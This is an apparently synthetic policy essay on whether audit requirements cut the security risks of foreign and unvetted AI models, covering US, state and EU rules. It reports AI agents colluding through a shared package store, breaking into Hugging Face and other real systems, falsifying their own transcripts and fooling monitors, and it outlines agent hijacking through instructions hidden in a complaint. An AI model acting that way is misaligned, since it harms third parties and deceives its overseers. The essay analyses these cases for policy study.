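# Do Domestic Audit Requirements Reduce the National Security Risks of Foreign and Unvetted AI Models?

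## The security risks and the case for audits

An audit requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) obliges the people who build or use an AI model to let an independent party examine it against a stated standard. In the United States, legislators, think tanks and AI companies are debating such requirements because Chinese developers now give away models that come close to the best American ones. The worry is that a model built abroad, or released without serious testing, could leak its users' data, behave in ways nobody notices, be easy to attack or help attackers. American models can also be unvetted, meaning that no party independent of the developer has adequately tested them for the way they are used.

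### Open weights and hosted services

Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and write answers or computer code by predicting what comes next. Training stores what a model has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Some developers keep the weights private and run the model on their own servers. Customers use this hosted service over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. At least seven Chinese developers both publish weights and sell cheap API access, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

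American companies have adopted Chinese models. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The obvious attraction is low price. The committee chairmen, though critical of the trend, acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that the models also offer competitive performance, room to customise, and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. The letter is quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino,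 Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

Data security is another reason to use Chinese models. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that even major American companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

### Five routes to harm

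"Foreign AI risk" covers harms that arise in very different ways. They can be divided into five risk pathways: data exposure, hidden behaviour, exploitable weakness, misuse of capability, and dependence or influence.

Data exposure means that a user's information reaches people who should not have it. Stoyanovich (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, told a House subcommittee that the Chinese company DeepSeek, under its privacy policy, stores chat histories, search queries, device information and internet addresses on servers in China. Business customers can expose much more. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, a single API request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, and a startup that builds an internal coding assistant on that API sends pieces of its code to China with every request. China's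 National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support state intelligence work. Fedasiuk cites this law but no instance of its use on a foreign customer's prompts, so his case rests on what Chinese agencies could demand. A company that downloads the same model and runs it on an American server does not need to send any data to China.

Hosting a model locally does not protect against hidden behaviour, because the behaviour is stored in the model's weights. The extreme form is a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody deliberately builds into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Milder forms can arise without anyone intending them. For the 2026 study *What’s in America’s Code?*, the US defence contractor Booz Allen gave four Chinese models and one American model the same programming tasks and varied the description of the client. When the client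 was a US federal agency, three of the Chinese models wrote code with 130%, 20% and 5% more security flaws than when the prompt named no client. The American model showed no such increase.

The researchers found no backdoors. They also stressed that the effect appears in averages over many runs, since the same prompt yields different code each time, so the 5% difference deserves little weight. The 130% difference is much harder to attribute to chance, but counts of flaws in code cannot show whether anyone intended it.

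Even a model that does not deceive its user can have exploitable weaknesses, which are flaws that let a third party control it or reach its data. The form that most concerns security specialists is agent hijacking. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, a guest could send a complaint to a customer-service agent that has access to booking records, and hide in it an instruction to forward last week's records to an outside address. A weak model would follow it. Exploitable weaknesses also include ordinary software flaws. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* noted that the security company SecurityScorecard had found weak encryption in DeepSeek and possible openings for attackers to insert commands into its database.

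When a model's capabilities are misused, by contrast, the user is the attacker. Around the end of September 2026, somebody began breaking into South Korean banks, and officials came to believe that the intruder had used Artex, a Chinese AI security tool (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By mid-October, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

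The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) presented the episode as an early warning in its November report on Chinese models, but the attacker did not rely on Chinese models alone. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which reported that the attacker combined Artex with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and the American model Grok 4.6, in sessions of Claude Code, an American coding tool. Inspecting every model the banks themselves ran would not have covered the attacker's tools.

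Dependence or influence is the slowest of the five risks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model's licence requires any company that sells access to models as a service, and takes in more than $20 million a year, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article by a former State Department official, highlights this clause because the cloud company's customers might never see the terms. As an example of influence, the article cites a finding by Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Both harms can occur without a security flaw. At a June 2026 hearing, covered in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, one speaker feared that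 Chinese models would become the default foundation of the global digital economy simply because they are cheap and good enough.

### Evaluations, audits and guardrails

People in this debate often use "testing", "auditing" and "safeguards" interchangeably. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions, as the Booz Allen experiment did. An audit independently examines a model, its developer or its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, but it can also cover matters that no test of the model would reveal. For example, an auditor of a customer-service agent might ask where the company keeps its logs, who can read them, and whether the version in use is the one that was tested.

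A guardrail is a restraint on a model. Developers build model-level guardrails into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak. Whoever runs the model can add system-level guardrails outside the weights, such as filters, limits on who may use the model, or disconnection from the network. An audit requirement may make guardrails mandatory or only require a check for them.

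How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on its auditability, meaning the access, records and technical features that let an outsider check claims about it. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal computations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, but the practical advantage is limited. Stoyanovich explained that weights record statistical associations, and that reading them rarely yields an understandable reason for what a model does. She wanted developers to disclose their training data and evaluation methods as well.

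The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do much of the public testing, but neither approves models for sale. Commercial suppliers do not necessarily vet the models they offer. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would host DeepSeek-R1 and had tested it, but according to Just Security, it now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the risk assessment to the customer. A customer that skips its own checks because it assumes the cloud company has done them is running an unvetted model.

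### Who expects audits to help

A former State Department official argues in Just Security that the government should test Chinese models, publish the results, and then write standards with industry. The standards would start as voluntary guidance, as did earlier federal guidance on protecting sensitive information, which is now a condition of defence contracts. A CAISI able to do this work would cost about $60 million a year. A model that passed would be considered safe regardless of where it came from, and published failures would give the government a stronger legal basis for restrictions than suspicion does.

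All this assumes that tests can measure what matters, and the article lists backdoors among the things they can measure. Fedasiuk disagrees about backdoors, writing that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", although he too wants minimum test scores for models that American cloud companies distribute. His argument is stronger, because a tester can count how often known jailbreaks work on a model, but to rule out a backdoor, the tester would have to find the trigger without knowing what it is.

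Most corporate buyers run each prompt once before accepting a model. Booz Allen's researchers argue that this measures one sample, not the model's behaviour. A companion piece, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, adds that traditional tools and benchmarks cannot catch the problem. The House committees reached a similar judgement about "ordinary evaluations", but still recommended systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They also recommended an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

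Others would hold every model to the same requirements. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, American or Chinese, must pass tests before it reaches the US market, and notes that China already imposes its own political-content review on models offered to its public. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a comparable scheme with authorised auditors and certificates. Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

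The two market-access proposals focus on cyberattack skills, biological weapons and loss of human control. Tests for these mainly address misuse of a model's capabilities. They would reveal little about where a hospital's data goes or about the code an agency receives, so a model could pass without cheating and most concerns about foreign AI would remain.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to compulsion because CAISI already tests leading models before release by agreement with their developers (Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024). This argument is fair as far as testing goes, and the institute understates it for open-weight models, which CAISI can download without permission. Compulsion starts to matter after the test, when a developer or user would prefer to ignore the result.

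Another objection is that a country loses the use of a model that fails an audit and disappears from the market. In July 2026, 179 AI companies urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, though they accepted "proportionate safeguards". An incident that month gave them an argument. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was responding to a break-in and tried to use an American closed model to analyse the intrusion data. The model refused because its guardrails wrongly classified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

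### The claim in five premises

Stripped of the politics, the claim that domestic audit requirements reduce the risk depends on five premises.

1. The requirement reaches the model that could do harm, or the person or company using it.
2. Inspectors get enough access to examine what matters.
3. Their tests find the flaw, if there is one.
4. The finding leads to a fix, and the fix lasts.
5. Substitution does not cancel the gain. Substitution is a move by users or attackers from models that the requirement covers to models outside it.

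Any of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. The requirement may cover an American cloud company but not a copy of the model downloaded to a private server. An inspector with full access may run the wrong test. A developer may fix a model while thousands of people keep using the old version. Fedasiuk worries about the fifth premise because every layer of compliance adds friction, which may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, including unscreened services hosted in China.

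Because the first four work as a chain, their effects multiply. For any one pathway, a simple accounting formula is:

**net reduction = coverage × detection × correction − risk added by substitution**

The harm expected through that pathway without any requirement is set at 1. Coverage is the share of this harm that comes from models or users the requirement reaches. Detection is the share of the covered harm whose cause inspectors find. It combines the second and third premises, because inspectors need both good access and a good test to find anything. Correction is the share of the detected harm that fixes permanently remove. The last term is the new harm that arises when people switch to something outside the requirement, measured on the same scale.

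Suppose coverage is 0.6, detection 0.5, correction 0.8 and added risk 0.05. These figures, like all those in the table below, are invented. Audits would then reduce harm by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.19, or 19%. The other 81% of the harm would remain, even though coverage, detection and correction are each at least 0.5.

| Invented case | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Added by substitution | Net reduction |
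|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Tests find almost nothing | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| The rule reaches few of the harmful users | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Many users switch to riskier services | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

A negative result means the requirement has increased the risk. The product of three shares cannot exceed the smallest of them, so if tests find only 2% of the problem, perfect coverage and perfect repair still yield at most a 2% reduction, before subtracting anything for substitution. Spending money to raise the larger shares therefore reduces the risk very little.

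The formula omits some effects of audits. A developer who expects an audit may fix a model's problems beforehand, and the inspectors' findings will not record that benefit. But a certificate may also increase the risk by persuading a buyer to trust a model with more sensitive work than before. The five results cannot simply be averaged either, because a sabotaged power grid is a greater harm than a leak of customer addresses.

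Separating the pathways is useful because audits face different problems in each. Data exposure may be fairly easy to detect, since an auditor can check where a company's requests go. For misuse, the first problem is whether the rule covers the attacker. The person who attacked the Korean banks was not a regulated deployer. Substitution can also spread harm from one pathway to another. Suppose a firm runs Qwen on its own servers, finds an audit for hidden behaviour too burdensome, and switches to a cheap service hosted in China that the rule does not cover. Its code may still contain the same flaws, and its data now leaves the country.

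## Whether a model's origin shows how risky it is

A model is foreign if its developer answers to another country's government, and unvetted if it lacks adequate independent testing. American policy debates often conflate the two, but a developer's nationality does not determine how thoroughly outsiders have tested its model. Which models count as foreign also varies by country. For example, the Claude models, developed by the San Francisco company Anthropic, are foreign in the United Kingdom.

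### Four combinations

The British government's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, a foreign model, and reported an incident during its own testing, as Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026. British officials could not have learned about the incident from the developer's nationality. Similarly, American officials can't tell how easily attackers could hijack a Chinese model just from knowing that it is Chinese, because Chinese models differ considerably in this respect.

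A foreign model from a well-known company can circulate in versions that nobody has examined. Suppose a small law firm downloads a version of Alibaba's Qwen that a stranger has retrained to draft better letters, and uses it on client files. Tests of the original do not establish how the copy behaves, because retraining changes the weights. If the stranger lives in Ohio, it is also unclear whether the model still counts as Chinese. The firm may judge the model by its origin only because it has no other information.

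Outsiders do assess the domestic models made by the leading American laboratories. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The monitoring systems it looked at caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Outside assessment had improved understanding of these models but had not made them safe.

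A domestic model can also reach users with little testing, for instance when a startup publishes the weights soon after training. The startup's being American is no evidence that the model resists hijacking or writes sound code. Large laboratories face a related problem when they run unreleased models that they have not finished testing. Several models in the 2026 incidents described below were at that stage.

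### The argument that origin matters

The best reason to care about a model's origin is that a state has legal power over its companies. An order under China's intelligence law would be most useful to officials when the company hosts the model, because the company already holds its customers' prompts. Officials could also demand a change to the next version of a model, but they could not alter weights that a customer has already downloaded.

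Intent is harder to assess. A government that expects a conflict with the United States has a reason to plant a backdoor in a model that American agencies or power companies might adopt, while an American startup normally does not. But this infers intent from motive alone, and a foreign developer also has a motive to avoid backdoors, since one proven case could ruin its business abroad. Booz Allen found no backdoors, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because its experiment varied only the description of the client and would probably have missed a backdoor triggered by something else.

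Origin also affects what happens after something goes wrong. An American court can order an American developer to hand over documents and make its engineers testify. A customer with a complaint against a developer in Hangzhou would find it much harder to get that evidence. This would matter even if Chinese and American models had the same flaws, because the harm from a flaw depends partly on how quickly someone can find out what happened and force the developer to fix it.

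Critics of this reasoning include the Internet Governance Project, a research group that in 2025 criticized a Senate bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China. It accused the bill's sponsor of dropping "any pretense of risk analysis" and warned of damage to the open-source software on which AI systems depend. Much of its case is economic, and a restriction that hurts business can still reduce a security risk. A stronger, technical objection to judging risk by origin is that a Chinese model running on a company's own server sends no data back to China. Another objection is that in 2026, AI agents from the two best-known American laboratories broke into other people's computers.

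### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI used only internally.

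OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents did so, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

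Agents worked out how to falsify their own transcripts so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run, which may worry anyone designing audits. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in, so a rule based on origin would have allowed the OpenAI models that carried out the attack and excluded the model used to investigate it.

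The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, though they considered these often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

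Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026. In each, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security vendor's database.

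Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from points midway through the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's actions barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

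When the company later built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, would do so about 30% of the time. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

One partly right defense of American models is that these were hacking tests, which laboratories run without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a filter to its testing that stops an agent's attempt to escape and alerts a person.

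But milder behaviour of the same kind appeared in other settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four break-ins.

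None of this shows that American models are at least as risky as Chinese ones, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard a developer looks for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth break-in, which it found while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report, so its models would have looked safer.

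The incidents refute the assumption that a domestic model from a well-known company needs no outside examination. They also partly support the point about recourse. METR's staff could work at OpenAI's offices and question its employees, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR speak to its employees. But this access depended on each company's agreement, so a less willing American developer might have been nearly as hard to investigate as a foreign one.

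### The supply-chain label on Anthropic

By the July attack, the US government was already treating one of these two companies, Anthropic, as a security risk for a different reason. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government had never before applied it to an American company.

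The dispute was about terms of use. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and Hegseth demanded a clause allowing all lawful uses. According to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), the Pentagon held that it could not let a private vendor dictate how it uses a tool on individual missions. This worry about dependence is reasonable, because an army that bases its plans on a model has a problem if the supplier, wherever it is based, can withhold some of the model's functions.

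The designation's legal status is split because the government relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the court was reviewing a designation under one statute while a federal court in California dealt with a separate designation under the other.

The California judge ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, calling the record behind the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". A week later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk,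 according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

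The two rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. The Chinese journalist 杨, in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, explains that the statute in the California case covers only adversaries who might sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the statute in the Washington case requires no bad motive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, and it was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

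The Washington ruling separates supply-chain risk from foreign origin but does not tie that risk to testing. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal in the dispute, not to a failed evaluation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model on the market, so they cannot help an agency choose between suppliers.

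The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The complaint has merit. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the February order. By the end of the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, but only Anthropic was labeled a supply-chain risk.

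An audit could have addressed part of the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. An inspector could check whether a supplier can change a model after delivery, who approves new versions, and whether the customer can keep the old one. But an audit could not have settled whether the Pentagon should be free to use Claude in autonomous weapons.

### Where origin is informative

The value of a model's origin as evidence of risk depends on how good the available tests are. Take a hypothetical set of 100 models, 40 of them foreign, in which 20 of the foreign models and 10 of the domestic ones are easy to hijack. Excluding all foreign models removes 20 of the 30 weak models, along with 20 sound ones. A test that catches 80% of weak models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones removes 24 weak models and only 7 sound ones. Even if foreign models are weaker on average, origin is a poor guide to exploitable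 weakness because testers can measure that weakness directly.

Suppose instead that two of the foreign models carry a deliberate backdoor, no domestic model does, and the available test finds 2% of backdoors. Testing will almost certainly miss both. Excluding foreign models removes both, but also removes 38 harmless models. That might be justified for software that controls a power grid, but hardly for a tool that drafts hotel replies. Origin is much less useful as a guide to hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Booz Allen's results varied widely among Chinese models, and Anthropic's own auditing missed what Mythos 5 would do.

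The origin of a hosted service is highly informative about data exposure because it indicates which government can demand the data. Origin matters far less for data exposure once a customer runs the weights on its own machines.

A model's origin has little bearing on misuse. The attacker in South Korea combined Chinese and American models, and would presumably have used whatever worked. Whether a model is hosted or downloaded matters more, because a host can refuse service to an attacker, but no one can do that once the attacker has downloaded the model.

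A developer's home country matters a good deal for the risks of dependence and influence, because its government can affect what a model says about politics and whether foreigners keep receiving new versions. But domestic suppliers can create dependence too. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, Defense One reported that replacing Anthropic's tools might take the government several months or longer.

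## Which developers and users the law can reach

An audit requirement can reduce a harm only if it binds someone who can prevent that harm. Suppose Alibaba publishes a new version of Qwen on Hugging Face. An American cloud company copies the weights and sells access to the model, a hotel chain builds a booking agent on that service, and a federal agency hires the chain to arrange travel. Lawmakers could impose the requirement on Alibaba as the developer, Hugging Face as the model-sharing platform, the cloud company as the host, the hotel chain as the deployer, or the agency as the government buyer.

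### Five places to attach a requirement

The developer is the obvious party to audit because it knows what data it trained the model on and can retrain the model if an auditor finds a fault. But it is also the party most likely to be in another country.

American courts can reach an American company that hosts a foreign model, and the host can filter traffic or cut off a customer. But it did not train the model and can answer few questions about the training. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoors. Liability is more practical, since it gives the host a reason to test. Neither requirement would affect a company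 that downloads the weights and runs the model itself.

A platform such as Hugging Face could check who uploads a model, scan the files and remove them. But it would have to screen an enormous number of uploads, most of them harmless, and it cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it.

The hotel chain knows how it uses the model. It decides which records the agent can open and which actions the agent can take, and those decisions determine how much damage a hijacker could do. A proposal to make American firms disclose their use of Chinese AI targets companies like this one. But there are a great many such companies, and few employ anyone who could evaluate a model.

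A government buyer can set conditions for a foreign supplier without having legal power over it, because it can buy elsewhere. The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that standards like California's new certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state can spread to the wider market. That may happen with suppliers that want government contracts, but the state has no contract to withhold from a developer that gives its weights away.

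Most of the rules now in force or about to take effect in the United States and Europe are aimed at developers.

### Washington's voluntary review

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump had postponed the signing in May because he thought the draft might make the United States lose its lead over China.

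The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build classified benchmarks for the cyberattack skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A separate clause bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence.

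A developer can decline the review, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the NSA can assess any model and does not have to tell the developer the result. For an open-weight model, the NSA only needs to download the files. But classifying a model as covered creates no duties under the order, so an unfavourable score does not require the developer to do anything.

The details are in a separate framework, which the White House finished in early August and decided not to publish, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know its contents through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' August 4 *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, a developer would have to limit which employees can use the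 model and log who does. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

That exclusion removes most of the Chinese models that worry Congress. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework is a means of cooperating before release and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." His distinction is reasonable, since nobody can hold back weights that are already public. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models before release, when a review could still lead to changes. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

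An extension would still depend on developers volunteering. American companies have reasons to take part. They want government contracts and good relations with Washington, and the law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements with broad participation to become a standard that everyone must meet. A Chinese company has few of these reasons, and it has a strong reason to stay out because it would be giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray also warns that foreign developers in general could face objections from their own governments.

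The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further ways the review could miss a risk. The NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short. The review also concentrates on cyberattack skills and leaves out most other risk pathways. According to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026), the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they have not yet released. Such a model carried out part of the break-in at Hugging Face.

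Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed replacing the arrangement with mandatory reviews run by the Energy Department. Even without such a law, the federal government made Anthropic suspend access in June to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This shows that it can compel an American developer, but it has no comparable power over a laboratory in Beijing.

### Three state laws

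California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws for AI developers that use the same two thresholds. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model, or started to, and that had combined revenue with its affiliates of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
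|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Territory | No clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Filing duty for large developers active at least partly in the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual |
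| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that.

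Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under that section.

New York's law originally covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, and smaller models "distilled" from them, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs, if that training had cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Those provisions would have mattered for Chinese developers that American officials accuse of distilling American models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance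 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), no longer mentions distillation.

Only Illinois requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, so a developer could write a weak framework, follow it and pass.

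All three laws define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Most of the harms that make foreign models a political issue, such as data exposure and flawed code, fall outside this definition. Even the South Korean bank attacks would be hard to fit under it, because a person directed them and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

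The laws may also be short-lived. In December 2025, a presidential order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

### The European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than the American state laws do. The European Commission, which enforces these parts of the act, treats a model that can generate language or images as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American states' threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", according to its *General FAQ*. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act sets no revenue threshold for these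 duties.

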